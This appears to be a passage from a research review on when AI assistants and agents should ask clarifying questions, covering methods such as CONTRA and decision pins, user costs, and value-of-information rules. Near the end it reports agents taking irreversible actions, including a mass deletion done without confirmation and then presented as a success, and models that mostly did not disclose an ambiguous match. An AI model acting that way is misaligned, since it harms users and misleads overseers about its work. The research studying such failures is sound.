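*CONTRA* also reports what happened when the researchers removed each component, using GPT-5-mini.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
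|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 36.2% | 34.6% | 35.4% |
| No relevance check | 31.3% | 33.9% | 32.5% |
| No check for questions already answered | 26.5% | 32.4% | 29.1% |
| No comparison of programs | 28.0% | 38.9% | 32.6% |
| No selection after each answer | 21.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |

Selecting questions after each answer made the largest difference, followed by checking what the request already says. Comparing programs raised precision by 8 points but lowered recall by 4, because it also discarded some useful questions. This can happen when none of the test inputs shows the difference between the programs. A builder with limited compute could start with selecting questions after each answer and checking the request, though results might differ for other models.

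A question can also pass every check without being worth the user's time. A function could return an empty list or raise an error when its input is empty, but a user whose lists are never empty won't care which. Expected information gain would still count this difference, whereas the value of information would count only differences that make the result better for the user.

CONTRA asked better questions than direct prompting did, but the final code improved only slightly. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57.3% of final programs passed the tests, compared with 56.1% after direct prompting. With GPT-5.5, the pass rate rose from 62.5% to 64.6%, even though recall more than doubled, from 15.1% to 36.7%. If the test set had 328 problems, which fits these percentages, the gains were four and seven more correct programs. The models may have guessed many of the missing details correctly without asking, or failed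 for other reasons.

Testing every candidate takes six programs per question. Testing a question only when the model is about to ask it removed 66% to 96% of the checks. F1 changed by less than 2 points for three of the four models, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell from 50.5% to 35.7%.

### Keeping the user's choice as a test

Most of these systems need the user's answer only for the current program. Mitsui proposes keeping it as a *decision pin*, a record of the decision the request left open, an input on which two readings give different results, and the result the user chose.

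Mitsui's example is a function that computes the volume of a sphere from its radius. The procedure works as follows:

1. The model lists what the request leaves open, such as how to treat a negative radius.
2. For that decision, it writes two programs that are supposed to differ only in this respect. One raises an error for a negative radius, and the other uses the number as given.
3. The model proposes an input, and the system runs both programs on it. A radius of 3.5 gives the same volume in both, so the system rejects it. A radius of −2 gives an error in one and −33.51 in the other, so the system keeps it.
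4. The user sees the input and both results, and chooses one.
5. The system stores the choice. It adds the choice to later prompts as an instruction and also runs it as a test on the finished program.

Step 3 is needed because models often propose examples that don't separate the readings. For instance, a request for a function that returns the smallest number in a list may not say whether the function can reorder the list. To find out, a model may suggest the input [3,1,2] and check only the returned number, which is 1 either way. Ordinary test suites have a similar gap. Mitsui had three models write 600 test suites for requests with a known open decision, and 42.7% contained no test that could tell the two readings apart.

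Mitsui evaluated the procedure on 40 small programming tasks. Each had one open decision and two reference programs that resolved it differently.

| Result, out of 40 tasks | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Some proposed input separated the reference programs | 37 | 37 |
| The stored input still did so when all types of error counted as the same | 35 | 36 |
| It did so because of the intended decision | 34 | 36 |

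Building and running the two programs raised the first figure from 31 to 37 for one model and from 36 to 37 for the other. This step therefore helps most when a model can name a decision but can't find a good example of it.

The procedure also produced many pins about other matters. Only 37% to 40% of the decisions that passed the check were the one Mitsui had built into the task. The others may be real choices too, but asking about all of them would take up a lot of the user's time. CONTRA addresses this problem by selecting questions after each answer, though nobody has tested the two methods together.

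The pins were mostly accurate as tests. Mitsui used them to classify 703 programs, and they agreed with the benchmark's own classification on 96% of programs for one model and 97% for the other. On one task, some programs had no code for negative inputs and crashed by accident, and the pin misclassified these crashes as deliberately raised errors. A single example can't distinguish the two, especially when the test treats all errors alike.

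The pins worked no better as instructions than a clear sentence. When Mitsui checked the input named in the pin, all 210 programs handled it as the pin specified. On other inputs, pins did as well as a written rule that stated exactly when it applied. A vaguer rule, "invalid input must raise an exception", sometimes failed because it didn't define which inputs were invalid.

A stored test can reveal when one rule interferes with another. In one case, a rule required a function to preserve the type of number it received, so an input of 3.5 should have returned 29.75. When Mitsui added 11 other rules, including the one about invalid input, both models treated 3.5 as invalid and raised an error. Neither model detected the conflict in five attempts at comparing the rules' wording, but running the stored example exposed it immediately.

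Mitsui found only one pair of rules that conflicted in this way, too few to measure how often stored tests would help. No person chose between the outputs, so it is unknown how long the choice takes or how often people get it wrong. Mitsui supplied the relevant pin to the model directly and didn't test whether a system could recognise that an old decision applies to a new request. Mitsui also didn't compare the method with TiCoder, and the 40 short, separate functions in the study may not represent decisions in a large program.

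### Choosing the form of the question

A system can ask about the same open decision with several kinds of question. The third column of the table below gives the most information the system could gain from each kind if it were choosing among eight equally likely programs and the user always answered correctly.

| Form | Example | Maximum gain | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Should a number that repeats stay in the list?" | 1 bit | Judge a statement |
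| Test to accept or reject | "Should [1,2,3,2,4] give [1,2,3,4]?" | 1 bit | Check one result |
| Multiple choice | "Should it give [1,2,3,4], [1,3,2,4] or [1,3,4]?" | 1.56 bits for three options | Compare the options |
| Request for an output | "What should [1,2,3,2,4] give?" | 3 bits | Work out the result |
| Open question | "What should happen to repeated numbers?" | 3 bits | Think of a rule and explain it |

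A question with more possible answers can give more information, but only if the programs divide among those answers. For the duplicates request, asking for an output gives at most 1 bit if the eight programs return only two different lists. A multiple-choice question that splits eight programs into four equal groups gives 2 bits, the same as two well-chosen yes-or-no questions. The multiple-choice question takes one fewer round of conversation, but the user has to consider four options at once.

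In experiments with perfect answers, asking for outputs worked better than asking yes-or-no questions. After four selected questions on APPS, GPT-4o-mini reached 87.2% when the answers were outputs and 75.3% when they were yes or no. In TiCoder's experiments with a simulated user, GPT-4-32k reached 84.8% after one question on MBPP when the user corrected a wrong output and 81.6% when the user only accepted or rejected it.

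The order was reversed with real people. Participants in Fakhoury and colleagues' study were right 84% of the time when they accepted or rejected tests and 64% of the time when they supplied outputs. The study is too small to settle the matter, and the paper reports no significant difference between these two versions, but it is a reason not to choose a form of question based on simulations alone.

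Mistaken answers greatly reduce the information a question gains. If a user answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time, the fuller formula for information gain gives an evenly split question 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, slightly less than a question split 7 to 1 gains from a user who never makes a mistake. A simple question that people answer reliably can therefore gain more than a detailed one that confuses them.

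Kobalczyk and colleagues recommend questions with few possible answers that divide the solutions evenly. They argue that open questions take more mental effort, but they didn't measure it. Fakhoury and colleagues did, and found that supplying outputs took almost the same effort as accepting or rejecting tests. Their inputs were short lists and strings, though, and a payroll program's output would be much harder to work out by hand. None of these studies tested multiple-choice questions on people.

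An open question can reveal that every solution the model has generated is wrong. Information gain doesn't measure this advantage because it counts only those solutions. If all eight programs keep one copy of each number, the formula gives a question about repeated numbers a gain of zero. But if the user wants repeated numbers removed entirely, the answer would show that all eight programs are wrong. A user who rejects a test that every program passes also shows this, yet TiCoder scores such a test zero and ranks it last.

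A builder can allow for meanings the system hasn't considered without making every question open-ended. A multiple-choice question can include "none of these", with space to explain, and a test can let the user correct the output as well as reject it. For an important task, the system could also show one ordinary example on which all its programs agree. The user can check it quickly, and it may expose a misreading that questions about differences between the programs would miss.

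## What a question costs and how good the answers are

A question that would show which of two readings the user meant can still be a poor one if answering it is more trouble for the user than a wrong result would be. Guessing also causes trouble, but mostly later, when the user has to notice a mistake and wait for a new version.

| Cost | If the system asks | If the system guesses |
|---|---|---|
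| Reading and thinking | The user reads the question and works out an answer | The user checks the result and explains any mistake |
| Waiting | Work stops until the user replies | The user waits for a second version if the first is wrong |
| Interruption | The user leaves other work to answer | The user returns to a task that seemed finished |
| Computation | The system generates and tests questions | The system generates attempts and may waste them |
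| Rework | Little, if the answer is right | Everything that depends on the wrong reading |

### The user's time and attention

Short questions seem to take little effort. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half answered two questions, each with two options, before every recommendation, while the other half got the recommendation straight away. The people who answered questions rated the extra effort at 2.8 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7.

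They also spent less time on each recommendation, averaging 55 seconds to review it and 60 seconds to record their decision, while the other group averaged 81 seconds for each step. The 47 seconds saved may make up for the time spent answering, but the analysis didn't include that time.

Part of the saving may have come from people checking the recommendations less carefully. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. For example, if a user said they would install the lock themselves, the assistant might recommend one they could install but that would arrive in two weeks when the deadline was one week. People who had answered questions accepted more of the faulty recommendations (52%, compared with 39% in the other group) and more of the correct ones (76%, compared with 61%). Answering questions therefore made people more willing to accept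 any recommendation, but no better at telling good ones from bad.

Most of the extra acceptance concerned topics the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of recommendations with a fault in one of those topics and 43% of those with a fault elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a topic may feel settled once the user has discussed it, or that a recommendation may seem better when it follows the user's stated preference. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations. Either way, a builder should have the system check the parts of the result it asked about most carefully.

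The experiment fixed the number of faults, but good questions should reduce it. If the acceptance rates of 52% and 39% applied in real use, questions would have to prevent more than a quarter of faults for users to accept fewer faulty results overall. The participants also had nothing at stake, so they may have checked less carefully than they would for a real purchase.

These figures don't include the disruption caused by interruptions, because the participants had no other work to do. A developer who has moved on to another task has to remember what the assistant was doing before they can answer its question. A question sent in the evening may also hold up the work until morning, even if it takes ten seconds to answer. A builder can measure part of this disruption by recording how long users take to reply.

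Asking several questions together interrupts the user less often but makes each message harder to answer. *LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) describes a chatbot that interviews people about software they want. Early versions overwhelmed people with several questions at once, so the researchers told it to ask one at a time, or two if they concerned the same topic.

### What interviews cost and what they find

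Requirements engineers have long studied how to get information from users, a task they call *elicitation*. Their main tool is the interview, which Korn and colleagues say takes a lot of time and coordination and requires a skilled analyst.

Even in a full interview, the interviewer has to choose between covering many topics and exploring a few in depth. *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux, 2026) compared 21 untrained interviewers who used an AI tool with 22 trained interviewers who had no AI support. The tool prepared questions, tracked which topics had been covered and suggested follow-ups. The interviewers using it covered 9.6 topics per interview and asked 3.43 follow-up questions about each, while the trained interviewers covered 14.5 topics and asked 1.15 follow-ups about each. The groups differed in both training and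 AI support, so the study can't show which caused the difference. It also didn't test which group's interviews would lead to better software.

Korn and colleagues' chatbot found up to 73.7% of the requirements in 33 simulated interviews and made about as many mistakes as human interviewers do. Automating the interview saves the analyst's time, but not that of the person answering.

Interviews nevertheless compare well with the alternatives. *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Davis, Dieste and colleagues, 2006) reviewed experiments and found that interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective techniques. Sorting cards, ranking items and thinking aloud tended to produce less information. This supports having an assistant prepare specific questions instead of asking users to describe their thoughts at length. But other researchers had not repeated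 most of the experiments, so the ranking is tentative.

The review also found that an analyst's experience made little difference. But Hickey and Davis write in *Elicitation Technique Selection* that experienced analysts seem to uncover users' needs more successfully, and that less experienced analysts often choose the only technique they know or the one that worked last time. Experience may therefore matter more for choosing a technique than for carrying it out, though neither source tests this.

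Palomares, Franch and colleagues (2021) interviewed 24 practitioners at 12 Swedish companies for *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation*. Practitioners usually combined several elicitation techniques in each project. Meetings and workshops were the most common, except in small projects. A major problem was that needs and priorities changed, so even a correct answer could go out of date.

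Interviewers also have to decide when to stop. Pitts and Browne (1998), in *Investigating Evaluative Stopping Rules in Information Requirements Determination*, describe four rules that people may follow:

- Stop when you feel confident that you know enough.
- Stop when the latest answer adds little.
- Stop when you have covered every item on a mental list.
- Stop when your picture of the problem no longer changes.

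Pitts and Browne (2004), in *Stopping Behavior of Systems Analysts During Information Requirements Elicitation*, studied 54 practising analysts and found that some rules for when to stop gathering information led to more requirements and a more complete set than others did.

AI systems also need a stopping rule, and each rule has a weakness. The loop that Richter and Papadakis tested, which resembles the fourth rule, stops when all the sampled programs behave alike, and this can happen when every program is wrong. Under the second rule, one unhelpful question can end the conversation before the system asks the important one. A list of topics avoids both problems, but only if it includes the topic the system has misunderstood.

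### Why open-source developers rarely ask

Developers who receive unclear requests often don't ask about them. *Towards Better Requirements from the Crowd* (K C, Ghandiparsi et al., 2025) examined 50 feature requests for two open-source projects, the messaging app Signal and the social network Mastodon. Two annotators found that 34 of the requests were ambiguous, incomplete or both. Developers sought no clarification on 39 of the 50. Even if those 39 included all 16 clear requests, 23 of the 34 unclear ones received no clarifying question.

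Developers often had an easier option than asking a question, which was to point the user to an existing feature or decline the request for reasons unrelated to its wording. In one case, a contributor explained that a largely unmoderated timeline of posts from other servers might lead app stores to reject the Mastodon app, an objection that would also have applied to a clearer request. When developers did ask a question, it was usually about the user's goal or whether the feature was feasible.

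Some of the ambiguities were also harmless. One user wanted to delete old contact keys by long-pressing "them", which the annotators noted could mean the keys or the user's friends. Most developers would know from context which was meant. Each annotator spent 15 to 20 minutes per request finding and recording such defects, so a developer who checked every request this thoroughly would spend a lot of time on questions that don't matter.

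This is weak evidence that assistants should skip questions. Developers can ignore a request or turn it down, but an assistant's user usually expects a result. The count measures only how often developers asked, not whether the features they built suited the users.

### Whether late corrections cost more

A common argument for asking early is that mistakes become far more expensive to fix later. This claim goes back to the software engineer Barry Boehm, who reported the effect in 1976 and again in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traces its history. One of Boehm's charts shows the cost of fixing a requirements error rising about 40-fold by the time customers test the software. Another shows a 100-fold rise before delivery for large projects, with a flatter curve for small ones.

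The figures came from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in the 1970s. The original data are unavailable, and it is unclear whether "cost" means working hours or money in two of the sources. Many later publications repeat the claim without new data. Menzies and colleagues examined a table that listed nine sources as studies of the effect. Only Boehm's book used real project data, and four of the others were fictitious examples.

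Other evidence is mixed on how much harder errors become to fix later. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported that on large projects, fixing an error after delivery cost over 100 times as much as fixing it early. At NASA, certain minor errors took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours to fix late.

Menzies and colleagues tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. Most were small, with a median of six people working for 61 days. Developers logged their working time and recorded when each error arose and when they fixed it. The table shows the time per fix for errors that arose in the requirements.

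| When the team fixed the error | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Design review | 10 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Unit test, on separate parts of the program | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Integration test, on the combined parts | 33 minutes | 95 minutes |
| System test, on the whole program | 24 minutes | 126 minutes |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The only significant increase was for errors that arose in planning, where the median rose from 8 minutes in the requirements review to 24 minutes in the unit test.

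The data rule out a 100-fold increase as a general law. However, every project used the Team Software Process, which trains teams to look for errors early, and the data stop at delivery. Fix times also varied so widely that a moderate increase could have gone undetected.

A median also barely reflects rare misreadings that take very long to fix. In the failed project that de Bruijn and Dekkers studied, developers spent about 550 hours on a single vague requirement, over 1,300 times the median fix time in a system test. A few such cases would barely change the median for thousands of errors. A late correction during development may therefore take two or three times as long as an early one, with a small chance of taking far longer.

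The usual explanation for why later corrections take more work is that one changed sentence in the requirements can affect hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of documentation. An AI assistant can rewrite all of these with only some extra computation, so there is less reason to ask early about anything it can easily regenerate. But it can't unsend a message or restore a file that has no backup, and the user still has to notice the mistake and check the new version.

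The timing of an answer also matters when an AI agent does the work. In experiments with long tasks, *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that answers about the goal lost most of their value after about 10% of the task, while answers about the inputs stayed useful until about halfway. An agent can often add a missing figure late, but a wrong goal affects almost everything it has done. The simulated user supplied exactly the information the researchers had removed, so answers from real users might help less at any stage.

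Some corrections can't come early because users don't yet know what they want. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), several people who gave tasks to an agent that operates a computer changed their goals after seeing partial or finished work, for example by adding dishes to an order once they had seen the options. If the agent had asked about the order early on, these users would have given an answer that they later changed.

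### How people answer

Most experiments on clarifying questions use simulated users that answer fully and correctly. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested how well this matches real people. They created Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as scheduling drivers, assigning nurses and routing deliveries. Each task works as follows:

1. The agent receives a short request and a set of records. Some facts are missing from both, such as a vehicle having to return early that day.
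2. An operator, who is either a person or a simulated user, has the missing facts in a set of notes. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so "any other constraints?" reveals nothing.
3. The agent asks questions, uses optimisation software to find a good plan, and submits it.
4. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent can revise it up to twice. The operator can send at most 15 messages in total.

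Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. The participants had the facts in their notes, along with a check of each plan against the true conditions, so lack of information doesn't explain why they left out the correction.

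If every reply had the same independent chance of including the correction, an agent would need an average of 1.75 replies to get it from a person and 1.08 to get it from the simulated user. Tests with simulated users can therefore understate how many replies a correction takes. When a user rejects a plan without correcting it, the agent could ask which part is wrong instead of generating another plan from the same information.

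The omissions had little visible effect on the final plans. In the sessions with people, 7.6% of the final plans were unworkable, compared with 6.1% with the simulated user. The first plans were better with people, as 32.9% were unworkable compared with 48.5% with the simulated user. People gave slightly more facts per reply overall (1.36 compared with 1.24), which may have helped.

Tang and colleagues designed the study to imitate an expert who knows the day's facts without looking them up, so it measures how people pass on information they already have. Real users may also forget a fact or get it wrong. In one of Korn and colleagues' interviews, the interviewee had to ask a team which software the business already used. Programmers in Fakhoury and colleagues' study made mistakes when they had to supply a test's output.

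Tang and colleagues used the sessions to build a more realistic simulated user, which omitted the correction in 48% of its replies. On 24 tasks, replacing the ordinary simulated user with this one raised the number of optimal final plans from 17 to 20, but also the number of unworkable ones from 3 to 4. Because a more realistic simulator can improve some results and worsen others, an evaluator can't correct for an unrealistic one by subtracting a few points.

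### Whether agents ask about the facts that matter

Ask2Decide also measures how much each missing fact matters. A plan's loss ℓ is 1 if nobody can carry it out. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best possible one, up to a maximum of 1. If θ₀ is the planning problem without fact h and θ₁ is the same problem with it, the value of knowing h is

$$\Delta_h = \min_x \max\{\ell(x;\theta_0),\ \ell(x;\theta_1)\}.$$

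This is the loss that could still result from the safest plan x if the agent doesn't know whether h is true. If it is zero, the same plan is best whether or not h is true, so asking about h can't improve the result.

A fact can affect the outcome without affecting the decision. In one task, a company blends sweets, and the true prices of two ingredients differ from those in its records. Both differences reduce the best possible profit. But the true price of glucose syrup doesn't change which blend is best, so learning it has zero value. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, and learning it has a value of 0.093 once the agent knows the other facts.

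The value of a fact also depends on what the agent already knows. In a task with two vehicles, one has to return by 10:00 instead of 11:40. This fact is worth 0.353 to an agent that has only the records, but 0.007 to one that knows all the other missing facts. A system that ranks its questions once at the start may therefore ask some that no longer matter.

The benchmark includes look-alikes to test whether agents can tell which facts matter. Each resembles a useful fact but concerns a different object and doesn't change the best plan. One example is the second vehicle's earlier return time. An agent that asked at random would learn useful facts and look-alikes at about the same rate. The table shows results with the more realistic simulated user.

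| Model | Questions per task | Useful facts learned | Look-alikes learned | Loss of first plan | Loss when told everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The models could solve most of the problems when they had all the facts, but they were poor at finding out which facts they needed. Even GPT-6.1 Sol submitted an unworkable first plan on 58% of tasks. It learned useful facts only 11 percentage points more often than facts that only looked useful, and the gap was smaller for the other models. Each model attempted each task only once, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

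Asking more questions didn't solve the problem. On 17 larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions but learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the look-alikes. Tang and colleagues suggest using the optimisation software to rank possible questions. An agent could change one assumption at a time, rerun the software, and ask only about the assumptions that would change the plan.

The benchmark may be harsher than real conversation in one respect, because the operator's rules forbid answering general questions such as "has anything changed today?" A real dispatcher might respond by mentioning the vehicle's early return, so one open question at the start could replace several specific ones.

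Revisions reduced the loss to between 0.42 and 0.62. GLM-5.3 Flash's loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 although it asked almost no questions, because it could tell from each rejection that something was wrong. An evaluator who looks only at the final plan would miss the rejected plans, each of which takes up the user's time.

### What cheaper computation changes

Computation is getting cheaper much faster than people's time. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year.

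Richter and Papadakis estimate that drawing 300 samples for a short programming problem costs about a dollar, which is the price of about two minutes of the user's time if that time is worth $30 an hour. If the price of samples falls 13-fold a year, the same 300 samples will cost as much as about ten seconds of the user's time after one year, and less than one second after two.

As samples get cheaper, resampling becomes a better way to fix execution errors, but it still provides no new information about the user's intent. It can even take up more of the user's time if the system shows every sample.

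A system can save the user's attention by doing more computation before it asks a question. CONTRA writes six programs to test whether the answer to one candidate question would change the result. If computation cost less, a system could test many more questions this way, search the user's files for answers, and ask the user only the questions that would change the result and that the files don't answer.

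## Deciding whether to ask, act or wait for a correction

A system that has found a good question must still decide whether the answer is worth the user's time. To decide, it can estimate what decision theory calls the *value of information*, which is how much it expects an answer to improve the result.

### What an answer is worth

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the idea to an assistant that is unsure what the user wants. Let b(θ) be the probability that the assistant gives to intent θ, and U(θ, r) the value of result r to a user with that intent. If the assistant acts now, the best it can expect is

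$$V(b) = \max_r \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta, r).$$

Each possible answer y to a question q would change the probabilities from b to b_y. The value of the question is the average of the best expected results after an answer, minus the best expected result now:

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,V(b_y) - V(b).$$

The assistant asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds the burden of asking, and otherwise acts. For the request to remove duplicates, suppose 70% of users want one copy of each number and a correct list is worth 1. Acting now is worth 0.7 on average, and a truthful answer raises this to 1, so the question is worth 0.3.

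Expected information gain can rank a question highly even when its answer won't affect the result. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* gives the example of a user who wants an image of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of, and the wood is likely to matter more if the image is for a furniture catalogue. If oak and pine are equally likely, asking about the wood gains 1 bit of information. But if a tablecloth will hide the table, asking doesn't help because both answers lead to the same picture.

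A question can also be very useful even when its answer provides little information. An assistant that is 95% sure which of two accounts to delete gains only 0.29 bits by asking, but the answer could prevent a permanent loss.

### A rule for a single question

An invented example turns this into a rule. Suppose resampling delivers the right reading with chance p, and an answer from the user leads to the right reading with chance a. A misreading costs L and a question costs c, both in minutes of the user's time. Acting costs (1 − p)L on average, and asking costs (1 − a)L + c, so asking is better when

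$$(a - p)L > c.$$

| Case | p | a | L | c | Net gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request, costly misreading | 0.7 | 0.9 | 30 minutes | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Unclear request, cheap misreading | 0.7 | 0.9 | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | −1.4 minutes |
| Clear request, costly misreading | 0.95 | 0.9 | 30 minutes | 2 minutes | −3.5 minutes |

In the first two cases, asking breaks even when a misreading wastes 10 minutes. If answers lead to the right reading only 80% of the time, the break-even point rises to 20 minutes.

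In the third case, the system's guess is more reliable than the user's answer. Even a perfect answer would save only 1.5 minutes on average, less than the 2 minutes it takes to get one.

A fixed confidence threshold, such as "ask when less than 80% sure", works badly because the right threshold depends on how much time a misreading wastes. Rearranged, the rule is that the system should ask when p is below a − c/L. With a = 0.9 and c = 2, the threshold is 83% when a misreading wastes 30 minutes and 23% when it wastes 3 minutes.

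Dong and colleagues tested this with two guessing games in which each question carried the same penalty. An assistant had to identify one of 100 animals for 1 point, or one of 15 diseases for 10 points. In one comparison, the assistant that calculated the value of information kept asking about the disease for several rounds after a confidence threshold would have stopped it.

The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores across both games, after subtracting a penalty for asking questions. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and using a confidence threshold. For each penalty size, the researchers tried nine settings and kept the best.

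| Cost per question | Best alternative | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

The value-of-information method did better at the three lower costs without tuning, but worse at the two higher ones. At a cost of 0.20, the best policy was to ask nothing, but the method still asked questions whose cost exceeded their benefit, possibly because choosing the question with the highest estimated value favours questions whose value the model has overestimated.

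The hardest number to estimate is p. The share of samples that agree is a poor substitute, because every sample can misread the request in the same way. Dong and colleagues instead had the model state its own probabilities, which were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where mistakes are more serious. A builder with records of past requests could use the fraction of first results that users accepted as a starting estimate.

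### Acting first and accepting a correction

Every user has to spend time answering a question, but only those whose request the system misread have to spend time on a correction. If a correction takes 3 minutes and the user always notices the mistake, L is 3 minutes and acting is the better choice in the table above.

Users don't notice every mistake, though. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who got recommendations without being asked any questions accepted 39% of the faulty ones. Suppose an unnoticed misreading wastes two hours, with p = 0.7 and a = 0.9. If the user notices 95% of misreadings, L averages 8.9 minutes and acting is still slightly better. If the user notices 90%, L rises to 14.7 minutes and asking is better. Showing users what the system assumed can make acting first safer by helping them notice misreadings.

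A correction must also contain the missing information. Tang and colleagues found that people often reject a wrong plan without stating the fact the system needs. One mistake may therefore take several messages to correct.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measures how quickly a correction loses value in a long task. The researchers removed information about the goal or the inputs from tasks in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that requires external tools, then supplied the missing information after the agent had completed part of the work. The table shows how often at least one of three runs succeeded.

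| When the agent got the information | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the task | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Agents that learned the goal after 70% of the task did no better than agents that never learned it. Learning about an input after 90% was worse than never learning about it, perhaps because the agent disrupted work that would otherwise have succeeded. The groups were small, so only the larger differences are reliable.

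The paper explains the decline by how much of the work already depends on the missing information. If C(t) is the share of actions by time t that depend on it, and the agent can't undo those actions, the value of an answer at that time is at most

$$\text{VoI}(t) \le \text{VoI}(0)\,(1 - C(t)).$$

If 60% of the actions depend on a wrong goal, at most 40% of the answer's original value remains. An agent that prefers to act first should therefore show the user something before it builds the rest of the work on a guess.

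### Actions that can't be undone

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) notes that a user can read a chatbot's wrong answer and discard it, but an agent's actions can have effects that last after the conversation ends. In that case, L is the full damage, because no correction can reduce it.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring the previous state exactly:

- A complete record of that state exists.
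- Whoever is responsible for the action can restore it without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

Deleting a folder without a backup fails the first condition, and sending an email to a customer fails the third. A builder can sometimes avoid the need to ask by changing the action, for instance by moving the folder to a recycle bin or saving the email as a draft.

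When an action is irreversible, a system can also hold off, an option the simple rule leaves out. Suppose a deleted folder would take 40 hours to rebuild and the system is 99% sure which folder the user means. Deleting it immediately would lose 24 minutes on average. If users answer a confirmation question correctly 90% of the time, then under the simple rule the system shouldn't ask, because 0.9 is less than 0.99. But it could delete the folder only if the user confirms, and otherwise spend 10 minutes establishing which folder the user means. The average loss would then be about 5.5 minutes: 2 for the question, 2.4 for mistakes the user wrongly confirms and 1.1 for the extra checks.

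*CASEL* (2026) describes a controller that chooses what an agent may do at each step. It multiplies the estimated chance of an error by its consequences, and rules out acting directly if the result is too high. The agent can then try a reversible action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, but a person may have to approve an irreversible one. If the user's intent is missing, which the paper describes as something "more sampling cannot recover", the controller asks for clarification.

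Some agents take irreversible actions without any such check. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports a test in which Gemini 3 Flash carried out a mass deletion without asking for confirmation, then presented it as a success. In another test, a $5 million transfer failed only because the account didn't have enough money.

Agents may also fail to ask because they don't know a request is ambiguous. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations matched, and varied what the search showed. They tested 36 earlier models and three of the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI.

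| What the search returned | Earlier models that acted | Newest models that acted |
|---|---|---|
| One reservation, with no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| One reservation and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

The newest models always stopped if the search gave a count or listed both reservations. When it returned only one, nothing in the result indicated that there was another. In the simple rule, p was about 50% but looked like 100%, so calculating the value of a question wouldn't have helped.

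Zhao and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard that doesn't depend on estimating p. An agent may act only if each assumption behind the action meets one of three conditions: the agent has seen that it holds, the user has settled it, or the agent discloses it while the user can still undo the action. This leads to more checks than the simple rule, which is reasonable for deleting an account but excessive for formatting a report.

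Making an action reversible helps only if the agent tells the user what it assumed. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 of the earlier models a way to undo the action, the models that had held back acted more often. Of the 12 that acted after seeing a count of two matches, 11 told the user about the other match in at most half of those runs.

A tool that looks up records can require the detail that identifies the right one, so the model doesn't have to decide whether to ask for it. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a retail benchmark. When the search returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier models changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations. The researchers then made the tool require a street address and return only a matching account. This prevented all changes to the wrong customer's account, and the models completed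 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer with that name and postcode. The simulated users always knew their address and gave it truthfully.

### Simulating the conversation before deciding

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, present REVOIR, a method that compares asking with acting and allows for corrections. For question answering, it works as follows:

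1. A language model writes up to five guesses about what the user means. It scores how well each fits the conversation, and the scores become weights that add up to 1.
2. The model writes five possible questions. For each question, it plays a user who holds each guess in turn and simulates the answer.
3. After each simulated answer, it updates the weights, drafts a reply to the original request and scores the draft against the guesses. The average score, minus the cost of the question and answer, is the value of asking.
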